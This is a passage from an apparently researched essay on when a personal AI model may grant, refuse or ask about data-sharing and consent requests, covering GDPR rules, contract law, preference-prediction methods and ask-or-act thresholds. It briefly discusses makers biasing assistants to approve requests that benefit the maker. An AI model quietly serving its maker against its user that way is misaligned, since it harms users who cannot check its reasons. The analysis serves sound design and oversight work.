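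High agreement can also hide the most important errors here, in which a surrogate accepts something the patient would refuse. A separate paper with the same main title as the review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reports a study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. In a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates matched patients in 96% of pairs. But a surrogate who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time, because only five patients would have refused the drug. The surrogates predicted just one of those refusals. In another scenario, which offered a place in a clinical trial, 100 surrogates said yes, but 43 of their patients said no.

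Some errors also tend to go in one direction. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of family members named prolonging life as a priority, compared with 37.2% of patients. More patients than family members named staying independent in daily life (88.1% versus 65.1%).

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) examines whether a simple statistical rule could replace the relatives. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. It was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than average. Shalowitz and colleagues did not conclude that a slightly improved rule should take over from the family,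 as would follow if accuracy were all that mattered. They asked whether it matters more which decision is made or who makes it.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of software that predicts a patient's preferences. The surrogates welcomed the prediction as evidence, but a major theme of the interviews was that the surrogate should determine how to make the decision.

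The case for asking is stronger for an assistant than for a medical surrogate, because the assistant's user can usually answer, if not immediately then later that day. A surrogate decides because the patient can't, so doctors have to accept an error in about a third of cases.

### What European data-protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject, the person whose data it is, must express those wishes through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7(3) adds a right to withdraw consent. Seymour and colleagues, and Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025) in *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants*, explain what these conditions involve. Each condition is hard to meet when an assistant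 decides by itself.

| Condition | What it requires | The difficulty for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | A real choice, with no penalty for refusing | The assistant may accept only because a page withholds its content |
| Specific | A separate yes for each purpose | A general instruction may cover purposes the user never considered separately |
| Informed | Knowledge of at least who controls the data and why they want it | The user does not know in advance which companies will ask |
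| Affirmative action | A deliberate act; silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count | The software acted and the user did not |
| Open to withdrawal | Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting | The user cannot withdraw a yes they don't know about |

Morel and colleagues conclude that consent "cannot be fully automated" because it requires a deliberate act. This is the researchers' interpretation, not a court ruling. The user's instruction to the assistant could itself be the deliberate act, with the assistant only delivering the message. That argument is convincing when the user has already chosen a named company and a stated purpose. It is much weaker for an instruction such as "accept whatever fitness apps need", because users can't be informed about a company they haven't encountered yet. Freiberger cautiously describes his agent as a decision-support tool, not a legal proxy.

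The law is stricter still about sensitive data such as health, ethnicity and political opinions. A company that relies on consent to use such data needs *explicit* consent under Article 9. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, it warns that explicit consent may be hard to obtain with agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example if they can use the system without giving it sensitive data.

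Many permission requests fall outside these rules, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. When someone transfers money, a banking app can forward the account details because its contract with the customer requires it. Morel and colleagues also note that the GDPR does not apply to people who run an assistant on their own devices for private purposes. That exemption covers the user, but the company receiving the data still needs a legal ground for using it.

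Regulators have begun to write about agents but have not settled whether software can consent. In its *Tech futures* report, the ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop or deploy, and lists defining an agent's purposes too broadly among the risks. In the report's chapter on new products, *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO welcomes agents that would read cookie statements and compare them with their users' preferences. Two in five UK adults said in the ICO's survey that they never read cookie policies or settings, so such an agent could easily be more careful than its user. The chapter leaves open whether the agent could then accept the cookies.

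*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), suggests that people should be able to give, change and withdraw consent at any time while an agent works, and to consent separately to different types of data, uses and recipients. It also suggests controls that require an express action by the user before an agent sends data to third parties. The guidance is for organisations and does not address agents that people use at home, so it could serve as a model for personal assistants but does not bind them.

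### Refusals sent by software

Where a company needs consent under the GDPR, refusing is much simpler than consenting. Silence counts as no, so if the software refuses or never answers, the company still has no permission. None of the conditions in the table applies to a refusal.

California has the opposite default, so a business may generally sell an adult's data until that person opts out. The opt-out therefore needs legal force, and the law lets software send it. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal requesting that websites not sell or share the user's data. Morel and colleagues point out that it is enforceable under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Once the user switches it on, the browser sends this refusal to every site, including ones the user has never heard of. Consent given that way would not be informed enough to satisfy the GDPR. Another California law requires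 browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which is separate from the AI omnibus in force since July 2026, also treats consent and refusal differently. It would require websites to accept choices that software sends in machine-readable form. Software could send a yes only if that yes met the GDPR's existing conditions for consent, but the proposal set no such condition for a refusal. It also gave websites a transition period after adoption, so a builder can't assume that sites already have to comply.

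The law seems to accept a refusal sent by software more readily than a consent, but only where lawmakers have given the refusal legal force. Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, expressed much the same wish as GPC, but websites were free to ignore it because it had no legal mandate. Even a binding signal may achieve little. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reports that 87% of US sites ignored opt-out signals and that 56% of European sites went on tracking people who had rejected cookies. ITPro does not explain who measured this or how, so the figures are weak evidence, although they are consistent with the tracker counts for cookie notices in the previous section.

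Refusing a request can also harm the user, as with the clock app's notifications. The legal difference is a much stronger argument for automatically refusing tracking, where the user loses little, than for automatically refusing requests in general.

### When an agent's acceptance binds the user

Contract law is less protective. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. An agent that clicks "I agree" may therefore bind its user to terms the user never saw.

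An agent's click can have different effects under contract law and the GDPR. If the agent accepts a website's terms, and one clause allows the site to share personal data, the acceptance might form a valid contract for the service. The clause would not count as consent to the sharing, because the GDPR does not let a company bundle consent into non-negotiable terms. The user therefore bears the risk of being bound by the contract, while the company bears the risk of using data without a legal ground.

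It is less clear what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions and the user disowns the result. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares this with *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its own chatbot. When a customer's agent gives a consent that the customer later rejects, the customer, rather than the company, risks being held responsible for what an automated system said. Existing identity checks do not help because they identify the customer, not the agent. The paper proposes that organisations register customers' agents and compare each request with what the customer authorised. They would refuse any request outside that authority or refer it back to the customer.

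Few services today can tell when an agent exceeds its authority. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that an agent normally presents its user's own credentials, so the service takes it for the user. Until that changes, the user's best protection is a record of the agent's decisions. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal model of consent for agents, argues that the user must at least be able to find out which policies the agent agreed to, which clauses it evaluated at each action, and what reasoning it applied.

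### Who gains from a yes

The first entry in the worked example was sharing data with the assistant's maker. If the assistant may answer that request, the maker's software decides whether the maker gets the data. The maker can also gain indirectly, because approving a third-party skill can bring more business to its skill store and allowing tracking can help its advertising partners.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* defends delegation partly on the ground that agents gain nothing for themselves by accessing content for their users. This is true of the software, but Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the companies behind it have interests of their own. Their main example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in the app, collect data on what they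 buy from its competitors and favour its advertising partners. It does not tell users how the agent weighs these interests against theirs. Genasci Smith and colleagues do not show that Amazon has acted on this incentive.

Whether a behaviour is acceptable can depend on whom it serves. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge supports the person if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be manipulation if it mainly serves an insurer's rules about behaviour. The person may be unable to tell which it is.

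This kind of bias is hard to catch in permission decisions. A maker could set its assistant to approve requests on slightly less evidence when the maker benefits, and each wrong approval would look like an ordinary mistake. Freiberger names capture by vendor incentives as a risk and suggests that the agent show its reasons, which helps a user who reads them. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is not enough, because users lack the time to evaluate it and may never see the options the agent passed over. Lawsuits are unlikely to correct the bias either, since each user's loss is usually small and hard to notice.

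*Designing Loyalty* proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents, beginning with fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products against the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use the data an agent gathers for anything other than carrying out the user's instructions. US courts are unlikely to impose this duty on their own, because agency law requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. Legislation would therefore have to create it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft when the paper appeared in August 2026.

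### Requests that should always go to the user

If the assistant sent every request to the user, the user would go back to approving them without thinking. Genasci Smith and colleagues reject a general requirement of human approval because it would defeat the purpose of an agent. But the assistant should not approve a request on its own in five kinds of case.

1. A company needs the user's consent by law, and the user has not already decided about that company and purpose. Without the user, the consent is probably invalid in Europe. This matters most for sensitive data such as health records. The assistant can still refuse by itself if the user has asked it to.
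2. The assistant's maker, or one of its commercial partners, gains from a yes. The user can't check whether that interest affected the answer, and a more accurate prediction would not remove the conflict.
3. The request concerns other people's data, as with the weather skill and the contacts. Singh gives the example of an agent that wants to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice's consent does not cover the friends, so the agent also needs theirs. The user should at least learn that other people are involved before data about them leaves the device.
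4. The grant commits money, accepts contract terms of any consequence or would be hard to undo. A wrong yes here lasts after the user has corrected the record. For the most sensitive of these decisions, Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the user should have to authenticate, for example with a password, because a yes-or-no prompt is too easy to click through.
5. The request falls outside what the user delegated, or the assistant cannot tell whether it does. This applies however confident the prediction is. For the running app, the assistant could show the user its prediction and ask whether they want it to answer requests like this one in future.

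## Predicting what the user would answer

An assistant with the authority to answer a request still has to work out what its user would say. It can predict this from similar people's answers, the user's own earlier answers, or both. The best predictors get most answers right in tests, but their accuracy depends heavily on how many past answers they have and on whether the people who gave those answers understood the requests.

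### Finding similar users

Serramia and colleagues use collaborative filtering, the technique shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. It requires some recorded answers from each of many users, but no information about what a request means.

In the worked example, the assistant's profile of its user is (−1, −1, ○), where ○ marks the missing answer about skill developers. Two other people, Ben and Carla, have answered about the manufacturer and about skill developers. Ben's profile is (−1, ○, −1) and Carla's is (1, ○, 1).

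The method first measures how far apart two people are. For each element on which both answers are known, it takes the difference between them, ignores the sign, and adds up the results:

separation(u, v) = Σ |answer of u − answer of v|, over the elements with both answers known

The user and Ben have only the manufacturer in common, and they agree about it, so their separation is 0. The user and Carla disagree completely about the manufacturer, so their separation is 2. Two people with no answers in common have no separation at all, so the measure is not a true distance.

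Next, the method picks similar users from those who answered the missing question. It takes everyone within a maximum separation, ε, and if that gives fewer than a minimum number, ν, it adds the next closest users until it has ν. With ε = 0.5 and ν = 1, only Ben qualifies. The prediction is the average of the similar users' answers, which here is Ben's −1. The completed profile becomes (−1, −1, −1), and the preference distance is 0, compared with 2 when the user's own hurried yes was used.

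Because the separation measure is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of questions both people have answered. Someone who has answered five of the same questions as the user, and matches on all of them, counts as closer than someone who has answered sixty and differs slightly on one, although the sixty are much better evidence. Dividing by the number of shared questions would remove the penalty for having more of them, but a perfect match on five would still count as much as a perfect match on sixty.

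### Turning a prediction into a rule

A prediction is only a number between −1 and 1, and some predictions deserve more trust than others. Serramia and colleagues propose this measure of confidence:

confidence = 1 − ρ · min(average separation, 1) − μ · min(spread, 1)

The weights ρ and μ add up to 1. The average separation is the average distance between the user and the similar users, and the spread is the standard deviation of the similar users' answers to the missing question. Confidence therefore falls when the similar users are not very similar to the user, or when they disagree with one another.

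In the example both penalties are 0, so the confidence is 1. That is high for a prediction based on one person who shares one answer with the user, and a single answer can never have any spread. In the paper with the weather case, Serramia and colleagues suggested that confidence should also depend on how many answers people have in common, but the later formula leaves this out. A builder who uses the formula should set separate minimums for shared questions and similar users, as the researchers did in their experiments. They required five shared questions and at least five similar users.

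The confidence then sets two thresholds. The assistant prohibits the action if the prediction is at or below −1 + confidence/3, and permits it if the prediction is at or above 1 − 2 × confidence/3. If the prediction falls between the two thresholds, the assistant creates no rule.

| Confidence | Prohibit at or below | Permit at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 | 0.67 |

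Ben's −1 is below −0.67, so the assistant prohibits sharing with skill developers, which is what the user wants.

Lower confidence rightly makes it harder to reach either a permission or a prohibition. But at every confidence level above zero, permitting takes weaker evidence than prohibiting. For example, at full confidence, a prediction of 0.5 gives a permission, while a prediction of −0.5 gives no rule.

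The difference can matter in ordinary cases. Suppose the assistant finds six people who match the user on every shared answer, and it weights the two penalties equally. Five of the six fully approve of the request and one fully disapproves. The prediction is 0.67, the spread is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.63, which puts the permission threshold at 0.58. The prediction is above the threshold, so the assistant grants the request. If five fully disapprove and one fully approves, the prediction is −0.67, which doesn't reach the prohibition threshold of −0.79, so the assistant has no rule and must ask.

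A cautious assistant would do the reverse, since a wrong yes is often harder to repair than a wrong no. Serramia and colleagues don't explain the choice. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend moving the prohibition threshold towards 0 in sensitive contexts, which would make prohibiting easier. Swapping the two fractions would make it easier in every context. At full confidence, the assistant would then prohibit at −0.33 or below and permit only at 0.67 or above. How far apart the thresholds should be depends on how bad each kind of error would be for the user.

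### How accurate the similar-user method is

The test data came from a survey of 1,737 people about smart assistants. They rated, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable), how acceptable it was to share 15 types of data in various situations, including emails, banking data and voice recordings. Serramia and colleagues picked 347 of these people, hid about 35 of each person's answers and predicted them from the answers of the other 1,390. They used only 40% of each person's answers to find similar people, since a real assistant would have less information about its user than a long survey collects.

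| Prediction | Mean error, all test participants | Mean error, the 100 with the most varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of similar users | 0.595 | 0.748 |
| Average of everyone surveyed | 1.044 | 1.290 |
| Random guess | 1.608 | 1.877 |

These errors are apparently on the survey's five-point scale, since two random picks from 1 to 5 differ by 1.6 on average. On the scale from −1 to 1 they would be half as large, so the similar-user method's error would be about 0.3. The method also predicted some minority views correctly. For instance, most people disliked the assistant's provider having their video-call data, but the method identified many of those who didn't mind.

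A mean error doesn't distinguish wrongly granted permissions from wrongly refused ones, but the thresholds show how large an error a wrong permission requires. With fixed thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25, the assistant permits anything that it predicts at 3.5 or above on the survey's scale. To permit something a person rated 2, it would have to overestimate the rating by at least 1.5 points. Serramia and colleagues report that few errors exceeded 1 point, so the method probably didn't often permit something a person had rated unacceptable. But an overestimate of half a point is enough to permit something rated a neutral 3.

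The confidence measure also tracked accuracy fairly well. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.67 across all test participants and −0.74 for the 100 hardest to predict. For the full group, the best weighting used only the spread and gave the separation no weight, so agreement among the similar users was a better sign of a good prediction than how similar they were.

The researchers then recruited 50 people to rate some of the predicted rules, and kept the 47 who passed an attention check. Each participant answered 32 questions and then rated six rules, three predicted and three with random outcomes, on a scale from completely inappropriate to completely appropriate. The predicted rules were rated higher, closing 24% of the gap between the random rules' ratings and a perfect score.

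The gain is modest, especially since the study left out every case in which the method produced no rule. Serramia and colleagues argue that even a person's true preferences would be unlikely to score a perfect 5, because people rate inconsistently and bring in outside considerations. The study also used fixed thresholds, so it doesn't show that the confidence-based ones work.

### Adding the user's own history

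Wu and colleagues predict a user's answer by combining the user's own answers with those of similar users. Their data come from 203 participants in their study of an imaginary future assistant. Participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no for the moment and add "ask me next time".

The predictor has two parts. One is a newer form of collaborative filtering, which uses users' recorded answers to requests to learn a list of numbers for each user and each request. Comparing a user's list with a request's list gives a score for how likely that user is to say yes. This part can't make predictions about a type of data for which there are no recorded answers, which is a serious limit for agents that keep encountering new types.

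The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. Its prompt describes the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy, and lists their past decisions along with the query, the tool and the data involved. The model returns an answer and a confidence score. In the combined version, the prompt also includes the similar-user predictions, but only the confident ones. Including all of them made the results worse.

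Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers from people who had given enough of them. This left 181 participants and 7,563 decisions, 5,244 of which were grants. The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time, whereas an assistant that granted everything would have been right 69% of the time.

Accuracy combines wrong grants and wrong refusals, so precision and recall are more useful here. Wu and colleagues treat a grant as the positive outcome. Precision was 92.8%, so about 7 of every 100 permissions the predictor granted were ones the user had not granted. Recall was 85.2%, so the predictor refused about 15 of every 100 requests that the user would always have allowed. It also granted about 15 of every 100 requests that the user had said never to allow.

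The figure of 7 in 100 holds only when users would grant most requests, as they would in this dataset. Suppose the predictor made errors at the same rates, but the user would refuse 50 of every 100 requests. The predictor would grant about 43 of the 50 requests the user wanted and 8 of the 50 they didn't, so about 15 in every 100 grants would be wrong. A builder can expect a similar rate if the assistant first compares each request with the task, because that step settles the easy grants and leaves the predictor with harder cases, such as the weather skill's request for contacts.

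The predictor is more accurate when it can leave uncertain requests to the user. With a minimum confidence of 0.91, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only 25.9% of requests. The similar-user part alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests.

Even these shares overstate the predictor's accuracy, because the test set had no "ask me next time" answers. Those made up more than half of participants' answers about data the task needed. In those cases, the correct prediction would have been that the user wants to be asked.

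### Predicting without a history

New users are harder to predict, because the assistant has only their profile to go on.

| Past queries the predictor had for the user | Accuracy | Wrong yeses per 100 grants | "Never" answers it overrode, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 17 | 31 |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 12 | 25 |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 7 | 15 |

Without any history, the predictor was less accurate than an assistant that always said yes, which would have been wrong in 31 of every 100 grants. The predictor became much more accurate with a user's answers about just one to four queries, which a user could plausibly give in the first few days.

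Newer models don't seem to solve the problem. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked nine language models to predict how 1,000 people in five earlier studies, including that of Wu and colleagues, had answered questions about sharing data. The models saw descriptions of each person but none of their past decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an accuracy of 40.4%. This isn't comparable with 85.1%, because most questions had four or five possible answers and the model had to pick exactly the right one. But the same model reached 36.3% without any description of the person, so the descriptions helped very little.

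A person's stated attitude to privacy was often less useful for predicting their answers than their experience with AI, probably because people who worry about privacy still share data when they want something in return. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models associate experience with willingness to share, when these people may be more restrictive than the models predict. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

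Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, tried to predict users' answers from their profiles with a network trained for the task. Their method uses the fact that some permissions depend on others. For example, an agent can't place an order unless it may also use the shopping cart and the payment card. The network estimates how likely the user is to allow an action if they allow everything it depends on, then multiplies this by the probabilities for those other permissions. If the estimate for ordering is 0.9, and the probabilities for the cart and the card are 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.36. The predicted probability that the user would allow an order therefore can't be higher than the probability that they would allow the card access it requires.

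On Wu and colleagues' data, the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks requests, was 0.677, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard method without the multiplication scored 0.678. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.406, the best of the methods Cui and colleagues compared but still low. The test was harder than Wu and colleagues' own, partly because only "always share" counted as a yes, out of four possible answers. This definition is better for an assistant that acts without asking, because someone who answers "Yes, but ask me next time" has not agreed to automatic sharing.

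### Summaries that the user can read

A long list of past decisions takes a lot of computation to process and is hard for the user to check. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to condense the list into a short written description of how the person decides. The description is tested against the person's known answers and revised until it predicts them consistently. On new questions, predictions from these descriptions were up to 87% accurate, 6 to 17 percentage points better than those of a model given no information about the person. The descriptions were up to 20 times shorter than the raw answers, and predictions from them were about as accurate.

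A user could read such a description and object to it, which they can't do with a list of numbers in a graph. These descriptions become outdated. Those built from one survey reproduced the overall results of another taken a few years later, but did worse when the surveys were nearly a decade apart. Fawaz and colleagues also recommend that an agent detect when a user's preferences are unclear, point out the inconsistency and ask about it.

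Users could also write the description themselves. Fawaz and colleagues cite work by Groschupp and others on app permissions, in which a model given statements such as "I am very careful about sharing information" matched users' decisions up to 88% of the time. They add that such statements predict less well in unfamiliar situations.

### Who gets the errors

Results varied widely between people around the 85% average. In Wu and colleagues' study, the predictor made no mistakes for 12.7% of users and no wrong grants for 37.2%. For the fifth of users with the lowest accuracy, precision averaged 69.2%, so about 31 of every 100 grants were wrong.

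Users in the low-accuracy group had shorter histories, and their answers varied more from one area of life to another. One participant shared data freely for travel, health and the smart home but mostly refused in finance, shopping and social life. The predictor was right about this person 49% of the time. It seems to have applied the person's habits in some areas to others. Its predictions based on similar users were also worse for this group, and the language model tended to follow them even when they were wrong.

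People whose answers vary may be choosing carefully. Wu and colleagues looked at the ten participants whose answers varied most within a single area, and all ten rated privacy as very important. They often refused to share bank account numbers but allowed less sensitive details such as savings goals. So a person who considers each request separately, as we would want, may be harder to predict than one who always gives the same answer.

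The errors also differ by type of data. The predictor was always right about fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone agrees to share. It was right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where most of its errors were refusals. It turned down 87.5% of the payment requests that users would have allowed. It wrongly granted requests more often in the social domain, where it allowed 23.3% of the requests that users had refused. For employment details and travel history, the figure was 28.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that builders could set stricter confidence thresholds for particular users or domains, or let users decide on the most disputed types of data.

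### What the training answers teach

All these scores measure agreement with people's answers. If people answered without understanding the request, a predictor can match every answer and still get their true preferences wrong.

The two can differ widely. Wu and colleagues' participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary. The "always" and "never" answers matter most here because they are the ones the predictor learns from.

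| Was the data needed? | What the participant believed | "Always share" | "Never share" | Grants among these two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Needed | 41.8% | 6.1% | 87% |
| No | Needed | 30.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| No | Not needed | 16.6% | 41.4% | 29% |

Most of the participants' lasting answers were refusals when they recognised that data was unneeded, but about three in four were grants when they didn't. Misunderstanding may not explain all of this difference, since participants who spot unneeded data may be more careful in general. But a predictor given only the answers can't distinguish a considered grant from a mistaken one. If it is trained on both, it learns to over-share, and its accuracy score rises as it reproduces more of the mistakes.

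It isn't clear how much this affected the predictor that Wu and colleagues tested. They note that, after the first two parts of their analysis, they considered only data that the queries needed. If this applies to the predictor as well, its training answers were cleaner than those of an assistant in daily use, which would have many requests for both needed and unneeded data in its history. The predictor's scores would then also provide no evidence about requests for unneeded data, which are the most likely to produce a wrong yes.

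Similar-user prediction has the same weakness, because it averages other people's recorded preferences rather than their true ones. Suppose Ben was also in a hurry when a skill asked for his data, and his record shows 1 although his true preference is −1. The prediction for our user is then 1, with a confidence of 1, and the assistant permits the sharing. More users don't help if they all met the same badly timed request, because their answers would agree, so the spread would be small and the confidence high.

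A builder can reduce the problem by storing how each answer came about. The details that seem worth keeping are whether the task needed the data, whether the user had a real chance to consider the request, and whether the yes applied once or permanently. The predictor can then give less weight to a quick yes to sharing data the task didn't need. The assistant should also keep its own predictions out of the answers it learns from, as Serramia and colleagues' definitions do, or it will treat its earlier guesses as evidence.

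### Relying only on answers that settle the matter

Another approach is to answer a request for the user only if an earlier decision implies the answer. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ARIEL that does this. If a user let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. Approval of the partial number would not imply approval of the full one. When no earlier decision implies an answer, ARIEL asks the user.

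In ARIEL, a language model sorts data, recipients and purposes into levels, such as more and less sensitive, and fixed rules then check whether an earlier decision implies an answer to the new request. Compared with showing a model the past decisions, ARIEL reduced the error in the F1 score for approvals by up to 40.6%. It still worked with as few as 20 earlier decisions. The user can also see which decision an answer came from and correct that decision.

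The weather skill shows the appeal of this method. Sharing a location with the skill implies nothing about sharing contacts, so the assistant would have to ask. But ARIEL assumes that the earlier decisions were sound. If a request for the full number was approved automatically, ARIEL would validly infer approval for every request for part of it. The language model may also sort the data wrongly. Flemings and colleagues also assume that nobody designs requests to manipulate the agent.

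*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes *Hedwig*, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues that uses developers' past decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent should ask for their input. The system takes into account that developers may want more oversight of some tasks than of others.

Users' approval of a predictor is limited evidence that it will answer as they would. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people help build agents to express their preferences about home energy. The participants corrected the agents' descriptions of them, tested the agents and mostly came to feel well represented. Some felt that their agent put their preferences better than they could. But when Fell gave the participants and their agents the same new scenarios separately, their answers agreed only some of the time. The agents were more decisive than the people and more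 like one another.

The study was small and did not concern permissions. But home energy is like permissions in that many people have no settled view until someone asks. A user without a settled view may read a confident prediction and adopt it as their own opinion. To check a prediction, the builder therefore needs an answer the user gave before seeing it.

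## Choosing between yes, no and a question

An assistant that is 90% sure its user would grant a request still has to decide whether 90% is enough. It may be enough for sharing a rough location with a weather app, but probably not for sharing bank statements. The preference distance doesn't help with this decision because it treats a wrong yes and a wrong no as equally bad. The assistant also needs to know how bad each mistake would be compared with interrupting the user to ask.

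A simple rule needs only four numbers:

- p is the probability that the user would grant the request after considering it.
- G is the cost to the user of a wrong yes.
- R is the cost to the user of a wrong no.
- c is the cost of asking, mainly the interruption.

### If users consider their answers

Suppose for now that the user considers every question and answers it truthfully. A yes from the assistant is then a mistake only if the user would have refused, which has probability 1 − p. A no is a mistake with probability p. A question always leads to the right answer but costs c. The expected costs, meaning the averages over many such requests, are:

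yes: (1 − p)G  no: pR  question: c

Asking is cheaper than refusing when p is above c/R, and cheaper than granting when p is below 1 − c/G. The assistant should therefore ask when

c/R < p < 1 − c/G

and otherwise grant the request if p is above this range and refuse it if p is below.

Suppose a user thinks one wrong no is as bad as five needless questions, and one wrong yes as bad as fifty, so c = 1, R = 5 and G = 50. These numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them. With these values, the assistant should ask whenever p, the probability that the user would say yes, is between 0.20 and 0.98. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 5 for yes, 4.5 for no and 1 for asking. An assistant that couldn't ask would do slightly better to refuse, even though the user would probably say yes. Yes becomes better than no only when p is above G/(G + R), which is 0.91 here.

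The full rule applies only to decisions the user has delegated. For any other request, the assistant must ask the user or withhold access, however high p is.

### Where the rule comes from

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), works through the same choice for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It either filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted help, or did nothing. Horvitz gives each option one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't, then plots each option's expected value against the estimated probability. The lines cross at two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. The rule above is built the same way, but it scores how bad each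 outcome is instead of how good.

The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants help before opening one. Missing wanted help is worse for someone in a rush, so LookOut should act at a lower probability.

The idea of assigning a loss to not deciding is older. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned separate weights to correct readings, errors and rejections, where the machine declines to name the character. Under what is now called Chow's rule, a classifier should decline when the expected loss from its prediction is at least the loss from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. Both kinds of error have a loss of 1, declining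 has a loss of c, and the classifier declines when p is between c and 1 − c. Setting G and R to 1 in the rule for permissions gives the same range.

If the penalty for declining is too high, the classifier should always guess. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit at 0.5 for equal error penalties, because that is the average penalty for a random guess. For unequal penalties, the limit is GR/(G + R), or about 4.5 in the example.

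Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to decide, whatever happens next. This is reasonable if the case then goes to an expert who gets it right, but with the weather skill it goes to a hurried user who decides wrongly.

### If some users say yes by reflex

Suppose now that a share *a* of the users who would refuse on reflection say yes by reflex when asked. Users who would grant the request say yes anyway, so their answers are still correct. The cost of asking rises to

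c + a(1 − p)G

and the assistant should ask only when

(c + aG)/(R + aG) < p < 1 − c/((1 − a)G)

With a = 0.5, another illustrative number, the range for asking shrinks from 0.20–0.98 to about 0.87–0.96.

| p | Yes | No | Question, considered answers | Question, half of refusers say yes by reflex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 0.5 | 1 | 23.5 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 2.5 | 1 | 13.5 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
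| 0.97 | 1.5 | 4.85 | 1 | 1.75 |

At p = 0.5, half of all users would refuse on reflection. Asking is the best option if users consider their answers. But if half of those who would refuse say yes by reflex, a quarter of the questions end in a wrong yes, and the expected loss from asking is more than five times that from refusing. Refusing is wrong more often, in half of all cases, but each mistake carries a loss of only 5 because the user can still grant the access later. A wrong yes is more serious because users can't get their contacts back once a developer has them.

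It doesn't take many reflexive answers to change the decision. At p = 0.5, refusing becomes the better option once *a* passes 0.06.

| Share of refusers who say yes by reflex | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 and 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 and 0.96 |
| 0.78 or more | Never |

The last row follows from a general limit. Asking can be the best option only if *a* is below 1 − c/R − c/G. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, about 86% of testers approved the command, which is above the limit in this example. A builder therefore can't assume asking is safe, although the test didn't estimate *a* for personal data. Jenkins and colleagues similarly say that human oversight requires a person who can understand the situation and intervene, not just one who is nominally "in the loop".

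These results are consistent with the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the theorem assumes that the decision-maker may ignore the information. At p = 0.5 and a = 0.5, one yes in three is a reflex, so an assistant that could ignore answers would still do best to refuse after a yes. The question would then have been useless, but the total loss from asking and refusing would be only 3.5, not 13.5. In practice, an assistant can't reasonably ask its user a question and then overrule their yes, so it has to decide before asking whether it could rely on the answer.

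### The off-switch game

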